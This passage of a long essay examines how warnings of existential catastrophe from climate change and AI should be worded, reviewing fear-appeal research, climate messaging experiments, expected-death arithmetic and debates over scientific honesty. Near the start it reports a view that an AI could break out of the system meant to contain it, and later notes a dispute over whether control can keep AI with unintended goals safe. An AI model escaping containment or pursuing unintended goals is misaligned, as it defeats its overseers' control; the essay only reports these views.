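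On the other side, Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that predictions of AI catastrophe draw on science fiction and do nothing to show which policies would be realistic. Butterick is a lawyer who represents people suing AI companies, and has no wish to protect the industry. He also thinks AI could cause a catastrophe by failing to do what its makers intend, though he considers malevolent machines much less likely. He finds it plausible that an AI could break out of the system meant to contain it.

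Someone who says flatly that AI is not an existential risk is therefore making a stronger claim than Butterick does. In Bostrom's sense, even a 0.1% chance of extinction is an existential risk. A speaker who means that extinction is unlikely should give a probability, because otherwise a listener who accepts the 5% figure will think the speaker is downplaying the risk. A listener who puts the chance near zero will think anyone citing the 5% is exaggerating. Both listeners may be sincere, but neither can prove the accusation by pointing to what experts agree on.

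## What messages of doom do to concern, action and trust

Many people who object to calling a threat "not existential" fear that the phrase will make the public do less about it. Many who use the phrase think predictions of doom do more harm, because people who believe catastrophe is certain may give up. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and both sides can find support in the results.

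### How fear is supposed to work

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which explains why the same warning can move one person to act and another to look away. A person who hears a warning considers how bad the threat is, whether it could hit her, whether the recommended action would work, and whether she could carry it out. If the threat seems serious and the action possible, she tries to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated.

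When a threat seems serious but nothing people can do seems to help, they try to control their fear instead of the danger. They may avoid the subject, reject the message or minimise the threat, according to the summary of Witte's model in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. If the model is right, a prediction of doom can lead people to downplay a danger. "Warming will kill everyone and it is too late" leaves listeners nothing to do, unlike "warming will kill everyone unless we cut emissions".

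### What seventy years of fear appeals show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 27,372 people in 248 samples. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who had seen a frightening message with those of people who had seen a milder one or none. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

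| Type of message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Assures people that they can act or that acting will help | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

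Frightening messages worked better when they assured people that action was possible, as Witte's model predicts. But they also worked without that assurance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of fear appeal that backfired on average. This is evidence against the strong claim that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them do less.

In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. If the same is true of climate change, a campaigner who already warns of hundreds of millions of deaths would gain little by also warning of extinction.

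Messages that stressed only how severe a threat was changed people's attitudes and intentions, but the effect on behaviour was uncertain (−0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). A prediction of human extinction describes the most severe outcome possible, but a reader may not feel personally at risk.

About four in five samples were tested on the same day as the message. In the 27 samples tested more than two weeks later, the effects were no smaller on average. Those samples came from different studies with different messages, so the comparison can't show that any particular effect lasted.

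Climate campaigners also find it harder than health campaigners to promise honestly that the reader's own action will help. A tetanus injection protects the person who gets it, but someone who gives up flying gets almost no protection from climate change unless millions of others cut their emissions too.

### The 63-country experiment

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment conducted between July 2022 and July 2023 with 59,440 people in 63 countries, more than twice as many people as in all the studies in that meta-analysis combined. Each person saw one of 11 messages about climate change or, in the control group, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

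One message, written in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style, said that climate change was happening faster and would do more damage than scientists had thought. It said that readers who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Participants rated their emotions, such as fear, hope and helplessness, before and after reading it.

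Everyone then answered questions about their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, including carbon taxes and public transport. They also said whether they would share a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy to cut food emissions. They could then earn up to eight real trees, planted through a donation, by searching a page of 60 numbers for each tree and finding those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

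The doom message increased willingness to share the tip by 12.1%, more than any other message, but people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. Depending on which result they cite, people can argue that fear mobilises or that it paralyses.

Both results are weaker than they look. Agreeing to share a tip takes almost no effort, and the figure leaves out the third of participants who don't use social media. The tree task measured behaviour, but it came at the end of a long survey, and the messages that reduced planting also took the longest to complete. One of them was a friendly invitation to work together on cutting emissions, followed by 15 questions. Impatience explains the drop in planting better than despair does. When the researchers adjusted for completion time, five messages appeared to increase planting, but the doom message did not.

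The doom message also reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change, up to about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. These people were a minority, since average belief was 85.7, but they are the ones a campaigner most needs to persuade. The researchers estimated belief because they had not measured it beforehand.

The experiment can't show whether exaggeration works better than accuracy, because it compared the doom message with Dickens, not with a calmer account of the same dangers. It also measured everything in one sitting, so it provides no evidence about whether people shared more or planted less a month later.

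### The same message in a fairer test of effort

After finishing that survey, some participants in six of the countries did another task. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) report the results for 3,055 of them. In each of 24 rounds, participants could either rest for ten seconds to earn a small donation for charity or click boxes quickly for ten seconds to earn a larger one. The money went to a climate charity in half the rounds and a food charity in the other half. Because resting took as long as working, impatient people had no reason to avoid the work.

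People in the control group worked more often for the food charity than for the climate charity. Those who had read the doom message worked about equally often for both, a shift of about 3 percentage points towards the climate charity. So when time was equal, the message appeared to increase effort slightly, although it had previously seemed to reduce it.

This result is some evidence that fear motivates people, though not strong evidence. The measure is relative, so the shift could partly mean that people did less for the hungry. The doom message had no clear effect on a second measure, which estimated how much the required effort put each person off. The researchers also tested 11 messages without adjusting for the number of tests. If none of the messages had worked and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false success would have been about 43%.

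Cutler and colleagues have more confidence in two other messages, which succeeded on both measures. One described recent disasters in the reader's own region, and the other presented climate action as a patriotic way to protect the national way of life. Both related the threat to the reader's own region or country without invoking the end of humanity.

They also doubt that the tree task measures concern for the climate. It may mostly measure whether people like to finish what they start. In their sample, 61% of people completed all eight pages, and those who completed more pages later worked harder for both the food charity and the climate charity.

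### Stronger words and mixed emotions

In 2019 the Guardian changed its style guide to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" because it found "climate change" too "passive and gentle", as Young (2025) recounts in *Calling it the 'climate crisis' doesn't spur more action*. *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* reports two experiments with 6,132 people that compared ten terms, including "climate emergency" and "global boiling". In the first experiment, across 63 countries, 74% of people were willing to act, and in the second, in the United States, 57% were. The choice of term made no difference in either. However, the experiments changed only two words, and they measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

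Catastrophic wording can even reduce alarm. The review *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change* describes a study that gave people the same facts about how species loss affects health, but in different wording. Those who read the more catastrophic version saw the threat as smaller. The review calls the result unexpected, and it comes from only one study, but it fits Witte's idea that people sometimes protect themselves from fear by minimising its cause.

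More recent research has looked at what people do. *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured public, political and financial support for climate action, including donations. The most consistently effective message was that people could achieve something together and would feel good doing it. It increased advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that messages focused on positive emotions did better overall, and that a message about the historical responsibility of rich countries, designed to make people feel guilty, had no significant effect.

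A companion paper, *Climate Communications Evoking both Negative and Positive Emotions Drive Advocacy*, complicates this conclusion. It examined what people felt after reading the same 17 messages and found that hope drove advocacy, but so did anger, guilt and sadness. The two findings are compatible if a message can make people angry or sad without being designed to, or if a message meant to cause guilt mostly causes annoyance. A campaigner who wants action may do best to describe real losses and then explain what people can do about them. This is close to Witte's advice, and it applies whether or not humanity would survive the catastrophe.

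### Warnings about AI

Few researchers have examined how people change their minds when they hear arguments about existential risk from AI, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, who said before and after the talk how great they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. These questions were about beliefs, as were those Hoes and Gilardi used to find that their headlines made people somewhat more convinced of the danger.

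Experts seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had AI experts read articles about safety. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

One of the older studies in the fear meta-analysis shows a similar pattern. A warning about an invented drug had an effect of 1.66 on people's intentions, while warnings about marijuana had no clear effect on users or non-users. If people are easier to persuade about unfamiliar dangers, warnings about AI may become less effective as people hear more of them. None of this research shows whether anyone who became more worried about AI acted on that worry.

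### The missing test of reassurance

No one seems to have published an experiment measuring how people behave after being told that climate change or AI will not end humanity. The experiments by Juanchich and colleagues come closest, but they tested phrases such as "unlikely" and didn't measure climate action. Both those who say that "not existential" makes people complacent and those who say it cures despair are extrapolating from research on other messages.

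Research on fear suggests that a warning may lose little of its effect if it leaves out extinction but still describes serious harm. Saying that the catastrophe won't cause extinction is different, because listeners may draw further conclusions from the denial.

*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports that people who accepted good news about the climate more readily than bad news tended to behave in less environmentally friendly ways later. If told that humanity will survive but millions could starve, they might remember only the first part. The study did not test that message, and the link could arise because people who don't want to change their habits prefer good news.

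A useful experiment would give some people an account of serious climate harm, others the same account with a statement that humanity will survive, and others the statement alone. It would then record what they did over several months. Researchers would need to analyze people who had already given up separately from the rest, because an overall average could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

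### Young people who think humanity is doomed

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and the United States. They found that 56% believed "humanity is doomed" and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

These figures suggest that the statement "climate change will not end humanity" could correct a common belief among the young. But people can agree that humanity is doomed without accepting doomism, which also holds that action is pointless. A student may think humanity is doomed under present policies and march to change them. Distress in the survey was also linked to believing that governments were failing and to feeling betrayed, and these feelings may lead some people to protest rather than give up.

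Later surveys provide more evidence about worry than about belief in doom. In a 2023 survey of young American adults, cited in *Hope and Fear*, 85% were worried about climate change and 38% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* found that average distress fell only slightly over a year, from 18.8 to 18.2 on the study's scale. In the same study, 91% were worried and 71.5% did not believe their own actions were making a difference.

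Witte's model predicts that this combination of high worry and low confidence will lead people to avoid the subject. But a young person who thinks, perhaps rightly, that her own recycling makes no difference may still believe that a new law would.

Research on anxiety partly supports the view that distress leads to action. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* found that people who were more anxious about the environment supported climate policy more, were more willing to share information and put more effort into helping. According to *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, intense anxiety can paralyse people, but studies increasingly link climate anxiety with action. People who care more about the climate probably both worry more and do more, so the link doesn't show that making people anxious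 would make them act.

The kind of fear may matter as well. *Fear motivates and dread stalls* (Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analysed the emotions of the 63-country study's 418 British participants. People who felt more fear supported climate policy more, while those who felt more dread supported it less. Neither emotion predicted how many trees they planted. The researchers suggest that dread may be fear so intense that people defend themselves against it.

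The title overstates what the study can show. At the end of the survey, after answering the policy questions, participants rated their general mood rather than their feelings about climate change. Emotions and gender together accounted for only about 5% of the differences in policy support. Fear and dread also overlap, so a study of this size may not separate them reliably.

Anxiety and a belief in doom can have opposite effects, since a person may be frightened because she thinks there is still something to save. Researchers who survey people only about how worried they are can't distinguish her from someone who has given up.

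### What alarm does to trust

A frightening message may raise money but damage the sender's reputation. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), people talked to chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Pessimistic chatbots received larger donations than optimistic ones, although the overall effect of style on donations was not statistically significant. People also rated the pessimistic chatbots as less trustworthy and less competent.

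That last finding conflicts with Boyer and Parren's experiments, in which writers who mentioned a danger seemed more competent, perhaps because they gave useful information about a hazard, whereas the chatbots expressed a gloomy attitude. A scientist might therefore gain respect by describing a specific danger but lose it by sounding pessimistic. But people may judge a chatbot differently from a scientist, and a single conversation can't show how years of warnings affect trust.

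Lost trust could weaken later warnings. In a 1975 study included in the fear meta-analysis, women read frightening messages that recommended a medical test. When the message gave no assurance that acting would help, its effect was 0.58 if it came from a credible source and −0.19 if it didn't. With the assurance, the effects were 0.89 and 0.31, respectively. Credibility mattered at least as much as the assurance. Each comparison involved only 76 women, and other studies in the meta-analysis found smaller differences between sources or no difference in the expected direction.

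The evidence on false alarms comes mainly from studies about weather. In the road-salting experiment, people followed advice less when more of the earlier advice had turned out to be needless. In their 2015 survey research on tornado warnings, Ripberger and colleagues found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the US National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. The experiment recorded decisions in a game and the survey recorded intentions, so neither shows what people do in a real storm.

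Weather forecasters issue many warnings, and the public soon learns whether each was right. But most predictions of extinction have no near deadline, and the public can only ever learn that one was wrong, because nobody would be left to see one come true. The failures are most visible when the prediction named a date.

The more confident a forecaster was in a failed prediction, the more trust they should lose. Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be right. One puts the chance of a catastrophe this decade at 10% and the other at 1%. If the decade passes safely, the listener should lower the probability that the first is right only from 50% to 48%. If the first forecaster had said 95%, that probability should fall to 5%.

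Real listeners may be less forgiving and treat even a 10% warning as a mistake if the catastrophe doesn't happen. But a forecaster who stated the 10% can point to it later in their defence, unlike one who said only "we are doomed".

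## Whether effective action needs accurate framing

Suppose a campaigner wins a carbon tax by telling voters that climate change will kill everyone. She may think the tax matters more than whether she was right. Her critics often argue that nobody can deal well with a danger they have misjudged. Their argument has four premises: money, time and attention are limited; the right response to a risk depends on its size and kind; exaggeration leads people to choose a worse response; and people who discover the exaggeration trust the speaker less next time. Gates relied on the first three when he wrote that a doomsday outlook was diverting resources from better uses.

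### Four premises and their weak points

The premise about limited resources is true of any single budget, but a warning can make the budget bigger. The economist Charles Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. No health department had that much to spend beforehand. An exaggerated warning about climate change or AI might also bring in money that would never have gone to malaria or schools. It would then take nothing from other causes, though the new money might still have done more good elsewhere.

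Effective action does not always need accurate framing, because some measures, such as cutting emissions, help however severe the danger is. But governments still have to decide how much to cut, and that depends on how much damage they expect.

A defender of exaggeration can answer the third premise by saying that the public underreacts. If listeners halve every warning they hear, a scientist who wants them to believe in a 5% risk has to say 10%. They would end up with an accurate belief, although she told them something false. But some listeners will take the 10% literally, and others will learn that she doubles her figures and start dividing them by four.

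It is also unclear how much scientists themselves underreact. Some researchers have suggested that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". A climate scientist writing for the blog RealClimate (2019) called the evidence for this "weak tea" and added that plenty of scientists are happy to make dramatic predictions. If scientists do understate the danger, they can correct this by reporting what the evidence supports.

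The premise about trust rests mainly on research about weather warnings, and honesty can also reduce trust. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that people trust scientists more when scientists are open about good news but less when they are open about bad news, so the best way to increase trust at present is to lie. The paper presents this as a problem and proposes teaching the public that science is fallible instead. Lying also works only until somebody notices, and opponents of climate policy have strong reasons to check what climate scientists say.

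### Counting expected deaths

Exaggeration does the most damage when it changes a decision. Estimates of deaths from climate change help show how large an exaggeration has to be to do that. The World Health Organization's *Quantitative risk assessment of the effects of climate change* (2014) estimates that climate change will cause about 250,000 additional deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. For 2030 it projects 95,000 from undernutrition in children, 60,000 from malaria, 48,000 from diarrhoea and 38,000 from heat among elderly people. The 250,000 figure still appears in the United Nations' *Health FastFacts* (2025).

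At 250,000 deaths a year, 5 million people die over twenty years. A catastrophe with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive will almost certainly not happen, but multiplying the deaths by the probability gives a higher figure of 8 million expected deaths.

| Chance of the catastrophe | People counted | Expected deaths or lost lives | Compared with 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
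| 1 in 100 | 8 billion alive now | 80 million | 16 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion alive now | 8 million | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion alive now | 800,000 | About a sixth |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 billion alive now | 80,000 | About a sixtieth |
| 1 in 1,000 | Also 100 billion future people | 108 million | About 22 times as many |
| 1 in 1,000 | Also 10 million billion future people | About 10 trillion | About 2 million times as many |

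If only living people count, the two dangers are equal when the chance of the catastrophe is one in 1,600. The best-known estimates for climate change run from about one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, so the catastrophe could be either the larger or the smaller danger. A listener told only that humanity is doomed, or only that it will be fine, can't make this comparison.

Counting future generations makes the exact odds of a catastrophe much less important. With 10 million billion future people, preventing the catastrophe would still take priority even if its probability were one in a billion. Someone who accepts that population estimate doesn't need to exaggerate the risk to justify prioritizing it.

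The figure of 5 million climate deaths is also incomplete. WHO left out river floods, water scarcity, migration, conflict and any abrupt breakdown in the climate or society. The World Economic Forum's *Climate Crisis May Cause 14.5 Million Deaths by 2050* (2024) attributes 8.5 million deaths to floods alone. With 14.5 million deaths, the break-even probability rises to about one in 550. The period matters too, because Ord's estimate of one in 1,000 covers a century, over which 250,000 deaths a year would total 25 million.

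Even a correct total doesn't show where to spend the next dollar, because some deaths are easier to prevent than others. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first would prevent a tenth of the 5 million deaths, saving 500,000 people. The second would cut the one-in-1,000 risk by a hundredth, saving 80,000 people in expectation. The first programme is better, although the catastrophe has more expected deaths.

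If a scientist overstated the risk as one in 500, double the true figure, the second programme would seem to save 160,000 people, and the government would still choose correctly. If she said one in ten, it would seem to save 8 million, and the government would choose the wrong programme. In expectation, 420,000 more people would then die. The government's choice changes when the stated risk reaches about one in 160, so a modest exaggeration is harmless here. But a speaker who doesn't know what the government is choosing between can't tell how much exaggeration is safe.

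### How the size of a risk changes policy

WHO's figures support specific measures. Many of the deaths it projects for 2030 are among children, so nutrition and malaria programmes would help. It expects deaths from undernutrition and diarrhoea to fall by 2050, as child mortality declines overall, while heat deaths rise to more than 100,000 a year. Health services would then need to do more to protect old people from heat. If the main danger were instead the simultaneous failure of several countries' harvests, grain reserves might save more lives than any of these measures.

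The size of the expected damage also determines how much a government should pay to cut emissions. *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements* (Vosooghi and Caparrós, 2022) cites a survey in which estimates of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide ranged from $13.36 to $2,386.91, with a mean of $54.70. Spending $100 to avoid a ton would be well worth it if the highest estimate were right, but it would exceed the harm avoided if the mean were right.

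In Vosooghi and Caparrós's model, the best amount to cut rises with the damage people expect. A simplified version shows the loss from exaggerating that damage. Let D be the damage avoided by each unit of cuts, and suppose cutting q units costs q²/2, so each further cut costs more than the last. The net gain, Dq − q²/2, is greatest when q = D, where it equals D²/2.

A government that believes the damage is 2D will cut 2D units, for a true net gain of 2D² − 2D² = 0. If it believed the damage was D/2, it would cut D/2 units and gain 3D²/8, three-quarters of the maximum. In this example, overstating the damage by a factor of two is worse than understating it by the same factor.

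The calculation assumes that governments do what is best for the world once they know the damage. In practice, each country gets only part of the benefit of its own cuts, so it has a reason to do too little. This is the best argument for exaggeration. *Information manipulation and climate agreements* (2014) models what happens when the media and environmental groups overstate climate damage. In the model, an exaggerated report leads more countries to join a climate agreement and eventually raises global welfare. But judged before anyone knows what the reports will say, allowing exaggeration could raise or lower participation and welfare. One possible reason is that countries that expect exaggeration also discount accurate warnings.

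Vosooghi and Caparrós consider whether the IPCC could achieve the same thing by keeping quiet. They assume that it can choose which findings to publicise but can't invent them, because others would check and its reputation would suffer. In their model, it sometimes withholds low estimates of the damage. This stops working as the IPCC becomes better informed, because if countries know that it has an estimate, they take its silence as a sign that the estimate is low.

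Jones calculates how much a country should spend to avoid an AI catastrophe. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, Jones thinks spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. By the same arithmetic, a 0.1% risk would justify about 0.5% of GDP a year, and a 0.01% risk about 0.05%.

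In most of the scenarios in Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. So someone who thinks the risk is 1% doesn't need to call it 50% to argue for a very large programme. In an article reposted by Quality Digest, Jones says that people don't have to think a disaster is 90% likely to want to do something about it.

Which protections governments should fund depends on the kind of danger. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience to restrictions on powerful AI. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call such restrictions brittle because these rely on a single chokepoint. The AI Futures Project disputes their view that controlling AI can make it safe enough even if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. If the Project is right, stronger computer networks will not be enough, and more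 of the money should go to research on AI's goals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI's future and says policymakers must act under uncertainty.

### Acting on a small chance

A person can think a disaster is unlikely and still take expensive precautions. Suppose a council must decide whether to evacuate a town below a damaged dam. A needless evacuation causes a loss of 1 unit, and failing to evacuate before the dam breaks causes a loss of 20. For simplicity, a correct decision causes no loss.

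If the probability that the dam will break is p, evacuating has an expected loss of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the dam holds. Staying has an expected loss of 20p, because staying when the dam breaks is 20 times as bad as evacuating when it holds. The two are equal when p = 1/21, or about 4.8%, and above that the council should evacuate. At 10%, for example, the expected loss is 0.9 from evacuating and 2 from staying. An engineer can therefore consistently tell the council that the dam will probably hold and that everyone should leave tonight.

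Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, found the same reasoning in Plato. Meno doubts that anyone can gain knowledge by inquiry. Socrates concedes that some of his reply may be wrong, but insists that people will be better and braver if they inquire. Using made-up values, Jeffrey found that inquiry could be rational even if its chance of success was one in 1,000. He noted that "faith" in such a case means committing to an action, not accepting a claim as true.

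The council already accounts for how terrible a broken dam would be by counting a missed disaster as 20 times worse than a false alarm. If the engineer also raises her estimate because of the severity, reporting 10% when the true probability is 2%, the severity counts twice. The council will then order an evacuation with an expected loss of 0.98, counting a false alarm as 1, when staying would have had an expected loss of 0.4.

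Other people may need the engineer's estimate for different decisions. For the town's hospital, a missed disaster might be only four times as bad as a false alarm, because moving patients out of intensive care could kill some of them. The hospital should then evacuate only if the risk is above 20%. If the true risk is 10%, the town should evacuate but the hospital should not. If the engineer says 50% to make sure the town leaves, the hospital will move its patients too.

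This method becomes hard to use when the disaster is extreme. If missing it would be a million times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is about one in a million, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI or climate change that precisely. A government that followed the rule strictly would have to take precautions against almost every catastrophe it was warned about. It would need to compare the dangers, which again requires the best available estimate of each.

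A more practical objection is that few people decide this way. In the landslide experiment, people evacuated less often when told a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one, even when the risk was the same. An honest speaker who says only that a disaster is unlikely may therefore prompt too little action. If she has time, she can give the probability and also recommend the action.

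### Schneider's double ethical bind

The United States had a summer of heat, drought and fires in 1988, and reporters linked it to the greenhouse effect. In his editorial *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider (1988) welcomed the public's attention but thought most of the coverage contained little science. He feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, scientists would lose the public's interest and some of their credibility.

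Schneider said that scientists faced a "double ethical bind". As scientists, they had to include caveats and uncertainties. Like most people, they also wanted to make the world better, which for him meant persuading the public to reduce a serious risk. A twenty-second item on national television could reach 50 million Americans, but it was too short for caveats.

He tried to deal with this by finding metaphors that conveyed both the danger and the uncertainty. He compared the weather to a throw of dice on which greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. One hot summer can't prove that the dice are loaded, but waiting for proof means adapting to more warming later.

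Schneider made the bind famous in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He said that to win broad support, scientists need media coverage, so they have to "offer up scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts. He added that each scientist must decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and said, "I hope that means being both."

Critics often left out that last sentence. In the March 1996 newsletter of the American Physical Society, the economist Julian Simon went further and quoted Schneider as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. After the issue had gone to print, Simon told the editor that the quotation was wrong. Schneider replied in the same newsletter, where he printed the full passage and said he had been criticising soundbites, not recommending exaggeration. He repeated his advice about metaphors and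 suggested that scientists write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who hears a short statement can look up the caveats.

The full passage shows that Schneider wasn't advising scientists to lie. But he spoke of a balance between honesty and effectiveness before hoping for both, and that hope doesn't help a scientist who can't have both decide which to give up. His reply contains a more useful rule. He wanted scientists to warn their audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, whereas "what to do" is a choice about values. A scientist who follows this rule can argue passionately for a carbon tax without changing her estimate of the risk.

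The pressure Schneider described also exists online. *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe and found that those mentioning uncertainty had a smaller online presence. Scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did. People who get their climate news online may therefore see more confident predictions of doom than scientists make.

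### Whether values may shape scientific statements

Schneider's rule assumes that scientists can estimate the odds without making a value judgment. Richard Rudner had denied this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists who accept or reject one have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

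Rudner's most relevant example is the first atomic bomb. Before the test, physicists needed to be confident that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Rudner wanted to know how high a probability they demanded, and why they thought it was high enough.

Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do. The same evidence might show that a vaccine is safe enough to give to monkeys but not to children. There is therefore no single standard of proof for accepting "the vaccine is safe", because people may act on it in very different ways. For the same reason, the engineer should give the town and the hospital the same number.

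Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 10%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that it is 10%, and she may be wrong about that too. He was right that estimates depend on judgment, as estimates of the risk of extinction from climate change do. But a scientist can express this uncertainty by giving a range, so she depends less on deciding when the evidence is good enough. Philosophers still disagree about the argument. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, writes that Rudner's paper "establishes no such thing" as its title states.

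The philosopher Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. In studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths in rats' livers were cancerous. Governments might regulate too strictly if pathologists wrongly called growths cancerous, and people might fall ill if they missed real cancers. Douglas thinks scientists should consider such consequences when they decide how much evidence to require, but shouldn't treat them as evidence. For example, a pathologist's wish to see dioxins banned isn't a reason to classify a growth as cancerous.

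This distinction applies to the claim that climate change will not end humanity. Because a mistake could be terrible, a scientist may say that extinction is very unlikely rather than rule it out completely. Her values make her more cautious about ruling out extinction, but they aren't evidence that it is likely, so they don't justify predicting it.

Stephen John, a philosopher at Cambridge, denies in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, explains that John thinks the public may mistake an honest admission of uncertainty for incompetence. On his view, a climate institution could therefore be justified in giving an estimate that is more precise than the evidence allows, if this gets people to believe something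 true. Figdor adds that John still accepts honesty as the default.

But in *Scientific deceit*, John (2018) doesn't allow scientists to exaggerate for a good cause. He calls this "wishful speaking", which means making a claim that falls short of scientific standards in order to gain the benefits of people believing it. His example is an epidemiologist who declares a vaccine safe without enough evidence, hoping that parents will keep vaccinating their children. By the same standard, a climate scientist shouldn't predict extinction to win support for a carbon tax or promise survival to comfort her students. An overly precise estimate seems unacceptable too, since the extra precision also lacks evidence.

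John's rule can also forbid sincere statements. He imagines a climate scientist who believes warming is worse than feared, but nobody has yet reviewed her evidence. If scientific standards require review, she shouldn't make the claim as a scientist, even if it is probably true. She could presumably still say she has new evidence that worries her, as long as she makes clear that other scientists haven't checked it.

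Other philosophers reject John's case against honesty. Figdor argues that scientific institutions compete with companies, campaigners and news channels for the public's trust, and that openness and honesty matter most for institutions that people no longer trust automatically. In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, Kelsall also denies that experts may lie or keep secrets to preserve the public's trust.

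In his reply to John, Moore (2018) cites a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer. Some feared, without good evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Moore uses the survey to show that experts often distrust the public as much as the public distrusts them. Like the doctors who hid bad news, a scientist who exaggerates it decides what other people should do and then tells them whatever will make them do it. A patient who doesn't know he is dying can't put his affairs in order, and a student who wrongly believes humanity is doomed may see no point in planning for old age.

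## How communicators word the statement, and what can go wrong

Scientists can describe a danger accurately in many ways, but some are much easier to misread than others. Communicators have found several techniques for saying that a danger falls short of extinction without making it sound small. Psychologists have directly tested the choice between "unlikely" and "a small chance". The other techniques are supported mostly by reasoning about language and by public episodes in which the wording went wrong.

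### Jim Skea's first month

On 26 July 2023 the IPCC elected Jim Skea as its chair. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported his first remarks under a headline about 3 °C of warming. He said governments' existing plans would lead "closer to 3°C than 1.5°C", but that governments still had a "toolbox" of policies that could keep the 1.5 °C goal alive.

DW's *Don't overstate 1.5 degrees C threat, new IPCC head says* (2023) summarises two interviews he gave to German news organisations that weekend. He told the magazine Der Spiegel that "the world won't end if it warms by more than 1.5 degrees", but that it would be "a more dangerous world". He expected many problems and social tensions, but no existential threat to humanity. He told the news agency dpa that constant talk of extinction paralyses people and keeps them from acting.

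DW and Balkan Green Energy News, in *New IPCC chief plays down climate change gloom* (2023), both kept 1.5 °C in their headlines, and the latter mentioned the more dangerous world in its first sentence. Brussels Signal (2023) ran a headline that began "Chill out" and said that global warming is not an existential threat. Skea had been talking about 1.5 °C, which he expected the world to pass by a wide margin on existing plans, and Brussels Signal stretched his reassurance to cover warming in general. His own phrase "more than 1.5 degrees" made this easy, because it fits 4 °C as well as 1.6 °C.

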